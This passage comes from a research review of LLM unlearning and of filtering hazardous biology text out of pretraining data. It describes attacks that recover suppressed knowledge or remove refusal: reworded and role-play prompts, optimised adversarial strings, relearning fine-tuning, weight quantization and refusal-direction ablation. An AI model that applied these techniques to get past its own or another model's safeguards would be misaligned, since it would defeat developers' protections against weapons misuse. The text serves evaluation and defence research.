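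Lee and colleagues checked the scale on TOFU with models that had never seen part of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.15 when it had missed 10% of the set and 0.50 when it had missed half. An 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower, at 0.10 and 0.46. The team also tested how well 20 measures could separate 30 models that had trained on the forgotten authors from 30 that had not. The depth score ranked highest at 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. TOFU's truth ratio reached 0.947 but was much less stable when the models went through a short round of further training. ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, scored 0.722.

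High depth does not guarantee that the knowledge is absent. The full model has never encountered hidden states like those RMU produces, and a large enough disturbance could spoil its predictions even if the hidden states still encode the fact. Lee and colleagues report that patching can find knowledge that other internal measures miss because the hidden states have shifted, so the full model tolerates some disturbance. The score also requires an untaught model, which makes it practical for TOFU but impractical for knowledge from pretraining, such as the material in WMDP.

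Hidden states can also be copied in the other direction, which requires no untaught model. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), researchers copied hidden states from the original model into unlearned ones, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. WMDP-style knowledge came back in models unlearned with RMU, SimNPO and ELM (which trains a model to treat hazardous text as a non-expert would). In the RMU model, it began to return once the early layers' states were restored. The later layers could still use hazardous content, as expected of a method that changes only three layers. The ELM model recovered later, after the states of almost all the layers that training had altered were replaced. In the SimNPO model, the important changes were between layers 5 and 10, but accuracy returned to its original level only at a deeper layer than in the other two models.

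These tests give good evidence about where each method acts but weaker evidence about what the model has kept. The copied hidden states come from a model that knows the answer, so they may carry the answer with them, as *Representational Inertia* acknowledges. The full model in Lee and colleagues' test also knows the fact, and its later layers can still use its own hidden states for earlier tokens. But they also run the test with hidden states from a model that was never taught the fact, which measures how far the answer's probability drops despite that help. The depth score compares the unlearned model with this baseline.

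Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, test for knowledge without using a second model. They take a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, replace the identifying details with neutral words, and subtract the neutral version's hidden state from the original's. The difference shows what the identifying details added. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it does not. In ten models, the differences were much more consistent for 96 Harry Potter questions than for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors. The comparison favors the method, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions, at 20 per author, must cover at least five authors.

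In a more useful test, Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, to three models and three subjects, and then attacked the roughly 45 resulting models. Attacks that placed helpful examples in the prompt tended to recover less from models with more scattered hidden states (rank correlation of about −0.5). This correlation is moderate, and its direction varied with the kind of attack. A developer who found widely scattered hidden states would have some reason to expect prompts of this type to fail, but would still have to try the other attacks.

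## Recovering unlearned knowledge by rewording, retraining and rounding

A recovery test tries to retrieve knowledge that an unlearned model seems to have lost. Suppose the model calls Carmen Montenegro a romance novelist, but a test gets it to give the original answer, "historical fiction". If nothing in the test could have supplied that answer, the fact was still in the weights. As with probes, a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the fact is gone. Most disputes over these tests are about whether the test supplied the answer, because prompts can contain hints and retraining can teach the facts again. Rounding a model's weights avoids this problem because it adds no facts, but it works only on some models.

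### Rewording the questions

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about TOFU's 200 invented authors and tried six ways of making it forget some of them. Two of the methods work through the prompt and don't change the weights. Their forget quality was acceptable when the model had to forget two authors, but fell below 0.01 with twenty.

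The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the weights. AltPO penalises the true answer and rewards plausible alternatives. Gupta and colleagues attacked all four with 40 questions about two authors the models had been trained to forget. One language model wrote and revised the prompts in eight styles, such as role play and appeals to authority. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

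| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, most direct style | Leaks, all eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 84.3% |

The three models with forget quality above 0.91 leaked in about three-quarters of cases, not much less often than the model that had unlearned nothing. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents this as a gap between seeming to forget and resisting recovery. But clever prompting explains only part of the gap, because the prompt style closest to a plain question leaked at least as often as the average in three of the four models. Forget quality is also a lenient test with only 40 questions, so a model can pass it and still state the fact when asked.

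Some of the replies are hard to explain unless the models retained the knowledge. The AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as an award one invented author had won, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. The SimNPO model's answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City is less convincing, because a model never trained on this author might produce the same answer from the surname.

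The percentages depend on an unreliable judge. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. One of these replies listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, yet scored 0.739. The third error was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Gupta and colleagues say that ten examples are too few to estimate an error rate. They also report that the judge's scores correlate strongly with word overlap (0.924), but this is little reassurance because the wrong answer about the parents shares most of its words with the right one.

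A more useful check would be to run the same attack on an untaught model, because some fluent guesses evidently count as leaks. If an untaught model scored 60% through such guesses, NPO would have achieved about half of the possible reduction, since (87.5 − 72.8) / (87.5 − 60) is 53%. If the untaught model scored close to zero, NPO would have achieved only about a sixth.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 replies. Gupta and colleagues scored these replies by their word overlap with the reference answers instead of using the judge. If the reference answers were in English, even a correct reply in Hindi or Japanese would overlap very little with them. The test recorded no leaks in either language.

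*Leak@k* reports that forgotten information reappears on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP without any rewording when researchers sample several answers to the same question, instead of taking the most probable token every time. Sampling is closer to how people use chatbots than the standard tests are. It also gives the model more chances to guess correctly, so the comparison with a model that was never taught the information matters here too.

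A prompt can even supply the knowledge it appears to recover. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of an RMU model's lost WMDP biology score in several ways, including fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples and adding a 100-token string found by automatic search. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, calculated how much information such a string could carry. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and picking one of four answers takes two bits, so

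$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The left-hand figure is the string's capacity, and the right-hand figure is the capacity needed to specify the correct answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 biology questions. The string could therefore hold those answers in principle. But its capacity is only an upper limit, and the search used only a handful of questions, so there was little opportunity to encode the answers to the rest.

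Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test answers and used that copy to find a string. Adding the string to the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though the original had never unlearned anything. In another test, a string brought an unlearned model's score to 53.9% when the model answered by choosing a letter, but to only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. One hard-to-guess fact recovered by an ordinary sentence is therefore better evidence of suppression than a higher average score produced by an optimised string.

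### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning tests are even more exposed to this objection, because fine-tuning on the forget set would also teach the material to a model that had never seen it. Fast relearning suggests that the knowledge was still there, but nobody knows how fast it must be to show this. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others.

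Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of a thousand unrelated people. A tester retrains it on 800 of them and asks about the other 200. One person's birth year reveals nothing about a stranger's, so if the model gets those 200 right, it must have kept them, and the retraining only undid whatever had stopped it from giving birth years.

The method tests for a strict kind of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Full removal requires

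$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on random wrong answers. The facts from pretraining were the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without the questions that shared information. In each case they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They then calculated

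$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every set of facts from pretraining, among models that had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material. This became one of the best-known results against unlearning, but the rate overstates how much knowledge came back because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 57%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model has regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 38%.

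The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented names and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, which suggests that those methods had removed most of this knowledge. This supports Ren and colleagues' warning about TOFU, which also tests unlearning on facts learned in fine-tuning, in its case about invented authors.

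They also built a case where they knew the facts were still present. They taught birth years to the first half of the model's layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the years and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of those years quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect suppression even when the model suppresses facts about only some people. It might still fail if each fact were suppressed in a different part of the model, because recovering one would not help recover the others.

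The argument also requires the two groups of facts to be independent. For the birth years, Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never learned any of them, and it scored at most 31.2% on the untrained half of the test. Feng and colleagues found that TOFU fails a similar check. Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, became significantly better at questions about some of the invented authors after training on multiple-choice questions about the others. GPT-4 wrote all the biographies, so they probably share patterns that a model can learn. For facts from pretraining, testers usually don't have a model that never learned them, so they have to judge whether one fact can be inferred from another. This is easy for the dates of separate events but much harder for questions in virology.

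The split also doesn't work for skills, because a model that relearns programming from some exercises should do better on the others whether or not it had kept the skill.

Newer methods have improved on the 2024 results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy after the same kind of split retraining on WMDP cybersecurity questions. According to the paper, older methods are weak because they separate forget text from retain text mainly along the directions in which hidden states vary most, and relearning easily reverses changes there. The new method also makes changes along directions with less variation, where more of the change survives.

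### Retraining on mathematics

Another way to avoid teaching the answers is to train on an unrelated subject. In 2026, the BlueDot project that repeated the noise-clearing test on Llama-3-8B fine-tuned six unlearned versions of the model on school mathematics problems. Two of them used ILU, an addition meant to help unlearning survive later training. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

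| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before → after mathematics | MMLU, before → after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

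The biology score rose for all six methods, and for five of them general ability did not rise by a comparable amount. The exception was gradient ascent, which had damaged the model so badly that its MMLU score was at chance. Mathematics training repaired much of this damage, so the higher biology score may reflect a general recovery.

The RMU result is the clearest. School mathematics contains nothing about pathogens, and a model that had only relearned how to choose a letter would score 25%. The knowledge behind the 69.5% score must already have been in the weights, so RMU had suppressed nearly all of what WMDP measures in this model.

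It is less certain how usable the knowledge is. In the noise-clearing test, only 40% of the RMU model's changed answers came with supporting reasoning, and only 47% did for RMU with ILU. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, although the grader knew where the answers came from. The NPO models still wrote incoherent text despite their higher scores.

### Reflection's tests on facts and programming

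In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) looked for an edit that a developer could apply after finding a dangerous ability in a finished model. The edit had to survive fine-tuning, survive the removal of the refusal direction, and leave neighbouring skills intact. Proud and Fram, who work at Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities in public models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

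Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. A much smaller model then proposed candidate answers, for instance Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and they asked the refusing models whether each one was right. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models gave it the strongest "yes" 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

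This is good evidence that the models still recognised the answers, though the choice was easier when the small model proposed few alternatives. It is poor evidence that an attacker would gain anything, because the attacker could have used the small model alone. Over all 159 questions, including those where the true answer was missing from the list, the refusing models selected the true answer 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most frequent proposal was right 85.2% of the time. To show a real leak, the test would need facts that the small model doesn't know. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the study.

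Recognition also survived RMU. In the deepest edits, the models ranked the true completion first for only 47 to 60% of the facts, but they still recognized every one when tested with yes-or-no questions. Dingeto found almost no recognition left after RMU, but used a different test on material that is probably less familiar to a model than capital cities. Proud and Fram ran RMU on geography 24 times, and every run damaged other abilities more than their limit allowed.

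Proud and Fram also tested two ways of hardening refusal, using invented facts about film directors. One gives the model a decoy direction, so that an attacker trying to remove the refusal direction removes the decoy instead. Five of the 12 models trained this way passed the initial checks, but a stronger attack cut the refusal rate of those five from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. The attacked models wrote fewer correct answers than undefended ones, but still ranked the true director first among four in 94 to 99% of cases. This ranking score is high partly because Proud and Fram only considered attacks that kept it at 90% or more. They designed the attack to remove refusal, not to restore the facts, so a different attack might have recovered more of them.

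The other approach trains the model to refuse even with its refusal direction removed. When Proud and Fram removed the direction, these models still refused in 89 to 99.9% of cases, whereas models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. But eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount they measured, broke refusal in both kinds of model, so training against removal of the direction gave no visible protection against fine-tuning.

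The researchers also tested a skill, programming in Perl, by running the programs the model wrote. Qwen3-8B originally solved 93.9% of 33 problems. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, its performance declined slowly for hundreds of steps and then collapsed, from 45.5% at step 367 to 11.4% at step 373. With RepNoise, a method that pushes hidden states towards random noise, performance fell sharply within a single step in all eight runs. This leaves a developer very little room to stop after the target skill has gone but before others suffer. In three of five attempts to stop an all-layer RMU run in time, the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, deteriorated too far before the run reached the Perl target. Five further runs with Bash added to the retain set all failed in the same way.

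The collapse does not prove that the knowledge of Perl was removed, because models edited in many layers tended to produce truncated or empty replies, which score zero whether or not that knowledge remains.

Editing a single layer did less damage, and all five runs could stop without measurable harm elsewhere. But the target was to remove only a little over half of the original performance, which would leave the model solving about 41% of the problems. Fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the loss in every run, which would take a model exactly at the target from 41% to at least about 68%. Eight programs are far too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill had presumably survived the edit. This argument rests on how little training was needed, because the split test doesn't work for skills.

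Proud and Fram also tried to find the weights or features responsible for a fact before deleting it. None of four such methods clearly beat edits that made no attempt to locate the knowledge. In one of these experiments, they reset the input vectors for the names of people and places in a tiny model, which reduced its recall of related facts to 6%. Copying in the corresponding vectors from another model raised recall to as much as 82%, but the copied vectors brought many of the facts with them. The same transplant raised recall from 3% to 60% in a comparison model trained without text about those names, so high recall after a transplant can wrongly suggest that the facts survived in the later layers.

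### Rounding the weights

Many people who run a model themselves first quantize it, meaning that they store its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. For a group of weights and $N$ bits, a common rule is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the values that the rounded weights can take. Suppose the largest weight in the group is 0.08, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.0423 to 0.0421. With four bits the gap is 0.01, and both values round to 0.04. With eight bits the gap is 0.000625, and they round to 0.0425 and 0.0419. Four-bit rounding has undone the unlearning for this weight, and eight-bit rounding has not.

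*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that developed NPO) found this effect in whole models. On average, models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit rounding. Rounding restores the knowledge because unlearning changes the weights very little. To protect general ability, researchers typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. Coarse rounding therefore makes the original and unlearned models nearly the same.

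Recovery through rounding is strong evidence of suppression because rounding uses no text on the forgotten subject. Resistance to rounding is much weaker evidence of removal, since the weight changes may simply have been large. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the changes in a few layers so that more of them exceed half a rounding gap, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gets better results by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. Both methods make unlearning more durable under quantization, but a model that adds a large disturbance to its hidden states would pass the same test with its knowledge intact.

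Part of the original result may come from a software setting. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) examined seven public code collections for unlearning, including the one Zhang and colleagues used. By default, that code keeps the weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format, throughout training. Any weight update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values disappears before the next update can add to it, which freezes 83 to 95% of the weights that should be changing. The remaining changes tend to be small, and coarse rounding erases them. The same unlearning methods might therefore look better with more careful training code.

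Proud and Fram encountered a related problem in their Perl experiments. They trained with 32-bit weights, but developers usually release models in bf16. Saving a model in that format returns a weight $w$ to its old value whenever the change is less than half a gap:

$$|\Delta w| < \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

For a weight near 0.0123, the gap between neighboring values that the saved model can store is $2^{-14}$, or about 0.000061. Ten training steps of 0.000001 move the weight by 0.00001, a sixth of the gap, and rounding removes the change when the model is saved. Ten steps of 0.00001 move it by 1.6 gaps, so the change survives. In general, rounding removes changes smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight.

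Because of rounding, tests of the 32-bit training version can overstate either unlearning or recovery. In Proud and Fram's early runs, unlearning reduced the probability of correct Perl programs 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the 32-bit versions as in the models saved from them. After the gentlest attack, with eight examples and a very low learning rate, the 16-bit version lost 82% of the regained Perl performance, though the uncertainty is large (51 to 107%). Attackers can avoid this loss by using a higher learning rate, which preserved almost all of the recovery. The number of cancelled changes does not predict the effect on behaviour. In another experiment, saving the models cancelled about 40% of the changes that had removed refusal, but their compliance with harmful requests hardly changed. Tests are therefore reliable only if they use the exact version that people will run.

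### What recovery should cost

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can undo it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal, because making the knowledge hard to reach might be enough. Since no edit to the weights can make recovery impossible, Proud and Fram aim to make it as difficult as possible without destroying useful skills nearby. Having to assemble specialist data and run a long training job would stop many people, but a defence that fails after eight examples, or after training on school mathematics, stops very few of those who know how to fine-tune a model.

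Retraining and rounding matter less when outsiders cannot access the weights. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, notes that the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that suppression is a plausible defence only where people use a model through an interface that the developer monitors. RMU's designers intended it mainly for such models, so recovering knowledge through the weights partly tests a protection they did not promise. Rewording still applies in full to closed models, and retraining applies wherever a company lets customers fine-tune.

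For open-weight models, the training needed to recover an unlearned skill should be compared with the training an equally capable model needs to reach the same level if it has never seen the material. Eight examples seem few for recovering half of a lost skill in Perl, but without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the examples. For hazardous knowledge from pretraining, the comparison is possible only if a developer left the material out from the start.

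## Deep Ignorance: leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025, later at ICLR 2026), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute deleted documents related to hazardous biology from a large body of web text, then trained several language models from scratch on the rest. They trained another model on the unfiltered text. The filtered models are close to the untaught model that earlier tests on WMDP lacked, since the only intended difference between them and the unfiltered model is the missing text.

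### Finding the hazardous documents

The main training text consisted of about 410 million English web documents. Having a large language model read them all would cost too much, so the researchers put a very cheap filter in front of a more careful one:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read 15,231 of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set and listed technical terms that rarely occur in general text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
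2. A program searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed this search and went straight into the training data.
3. ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had trained as a classifier, gave each passage of the remaining documents a score from 0 to 1 for hazardous content. A single passage above 0.0105 was enough to exclude the whole document.

Research papers look little like the rest of the web, so the classifier's training set also included papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and about 60,000 web documents labelled by Llama. Building and running the full filter took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model.

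Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more academic text and more questions and answers. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%.

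The term list deletes a lot of harmless text. In a test that included web documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A random sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". In another version, the researchers used the classifier throughout and raised its threshold to 0.5. This version removed only 0.9% of the web documents, a ninth of what the term list removes. Most of what the strong filter deletes is therefore probably ordinary biology and medicine.

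Some hazardous text also gets through. If 1% of the 410 million documents were hazardous, a filter that catches 98% of them would leave about 80,000 in the training data, so a filtered model may still learn some hazardous material. EleutherAI expects better classifiers to reduce both kinds of error, which it sees as an engineering problem rather than an inherent limit of filtering.

### A version of WMDP that is harder to guess

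WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models that saw only the four answer options scored between 50% and 55%. This is a particular problem for testing a filter, because a model that has learned such tricks can score well above chance (25%) with no knowledge of the subject.

The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 "robust" questions. The second is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. For each possible answer $a$ to question $q$, a program computes the average log-probability

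$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$$

where $|a|$ is the answer's length, and counts the answer with the highest $s(a)$ as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because some questions make no sense without their options. Guessing scores 25% on both. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
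| Questions answerable from the options alone | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| Robust questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Cloze test | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The filtered models score at or near chance on the cloze test, but on the robust questions they keep about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage might come from hazardous documents that the filter missed, or from general biology, which often lets a student rule out two of four options. The cloze result favours the second explanation, since that test doesn't let the model compare options. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the low scores, because when the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, both gained only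 about two points on the robust questions.

Researchers usually treat a score of 25% on WMDP as a sign that unlearning fully succeeded, yet a model that saw almost none of the material scores about 40% on the full set. An unlearned model that scores much lower than a comparable model that was never taught the material probably has trouble answering, regardless of how much it knows. When the researchers in the same study applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, it scored lower than the filtered models on the robust questions, but further training showed that it had kept far more of the knowledge.

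The weak filter hardly changed general ability, while the strong filter lowered MMLU scores by 1.7 points. The researchers tested harmless biology separately, using high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with WMDP, but a medical student would be most likely to notice a loss in those subjects. RMU reduced some models to chance accuracy on the excluded virology questions.

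### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

To test how hard the knowledge is to restore, the researchers fine-tuned every model twice through WMDP's entire biology forget set. This took 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two processors. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the set includes the papers that specialists used to write the questions.

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with two defences added to the unfiltered model after pretraining: circuit breakers alone, and circuit breakers combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's hidden states to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist it. The filtered models lasted longest. EleutherAI says they lasted more than ten times as long as earlier defences, which typically fail within a few hundred training steps.

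Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the circuit breakers, and the unfiltered model's knowledge of hazardous biology came back even though the articles had not taught it. Training on school mathematics had restored an RMU model's knowledge in the same way, as one would expect if the knowledge had only been suppressed. The Wikipedia fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores, and the simplest explanation is that they had little hazardous knowledge to restore.

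The filtered models also serve as a baseline for relearning tests. If a filtered model takes thousands of training steps to reach a score that an unlearned model of the same design reaches in a hundred, most of the unlearned model's knowledge must have survived unlearning.

Models that resist the attack may still be able to learn the subject. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining, and EleutherAI concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could run 10,000 at little extra cost. The researchers think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on. Such text is easy to find for WMDP's material, which comes from papers listed in PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. It may be much harder to find for truly dangerous knowledge, but the researchers do not know how the effort of collecting a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

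The researchers also tried to misinform the model by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false details and mixing the result into the last phase of training. These models were slightly slower to learn the real material, measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false documents tended to raise WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

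### Tests from 2026

Two newer studies measure filtering by how well a model predicts medical text, a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the rest of a document can stay in the training data. Its largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The effect grew with model size.

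*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent on restricted text. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of PubMed text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone. By the strict standard this no longer counts as removal, because a model never trained on the subject would be easier to teach, but a developer of open-weight models would probably prefer it anyway.

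Both studies used smaller models than EleutherAI's. Evidence about larger ones comes mostly from the companies that build them, and it is thin.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways to score a document, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents written by language models, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining set. They used a much smaller fine-tuned model that did nearly as well.

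With Sonnet added as a second filtering step, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A filter's accuracy on labelled examples is evidently a poor predictor of what a model will learn from the text the filter lets through.

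With the small model alone, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and no general ability dropped significantly. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures from the 25% that guessing would score:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33$$

The same calculation gives 46% for EleutherAI's strong filter on the full set of biology questions. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien called the two teams' results similar. But Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to prevent. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

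OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, it reused the filters for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had mattered, they trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability developed without the cut, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The two did about equally well on biology.

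That result is less discouraging than it looks, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred after a random half is removed, which is plenty to learn it from. EleutherAI's filter, by contrast, tried to remove every document on the subject. The comparison also concerns the halved datasets, so it gives little evidence about the weapons filter, whose effect OpenAI has not reported separately.

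AI companies disclose little about how they filter pretraining data. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* mentions filtering in general terms and gives no figures. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also notes that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered or how much computing it spent on filtering.

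### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the forget set. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because the questions then required only reading comprehension and general biology, and filtering had left the first and most of the second intact.

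Filtered models with circuit breakers resisted answering correctly even when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer, a case where filtering alone failed. Circuit breakers disrupt hidden states on hazardous text wherever the text comes from, so suppression can protect against information in the prompt when removal can't. Adding circuit breakers to filtered models also helped against prompts containing 16 worked examples, and against an attack that edits hidden states directly, which had been surprisingly effective on filtered models when the questions were multiple-choice. Circuit breakers added little or no protection against fine-tuning, and adding latent adversarial training to them made no large difference. Fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every combination of defenses.

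EleutherAI argues that a model given hazardous documents through a search tool gives an attacker little extra help, because an attacker who can find the right documents could simply read them. It also argues that a closed model's ability to use such documents can be useful, because a company could give only vetted biologists access to a database of restricted papers.

The first reply is convincing for questions that a single abstract can answer. It is weaker for an agent that reads hundreds of papers and combines what it finds, since a novice could not easily do that alone. When OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained it to search the web while reasoning about biology, because browsing had substantially raised biology scores in earlier work. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three,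 and it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. None of these studies included such an attack on a thoroughly filtered model, so they don't show how much a model's ignorance slows it down when it can look things up.

Another objection, which applies mainly to closed models, is that filtering is redundant. Developers already need a safeguard, such as a monitor, to prevent misuse of hazardous information a model finds online, and a monitor that can do this should also prevent misuse of what the model learned in pretraining. However, monitors make mistakes, and filtering limits the damage when they do. The objection does not apply to open-weight models, because users can run them without the monitor.

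### Inferring what the filter removed

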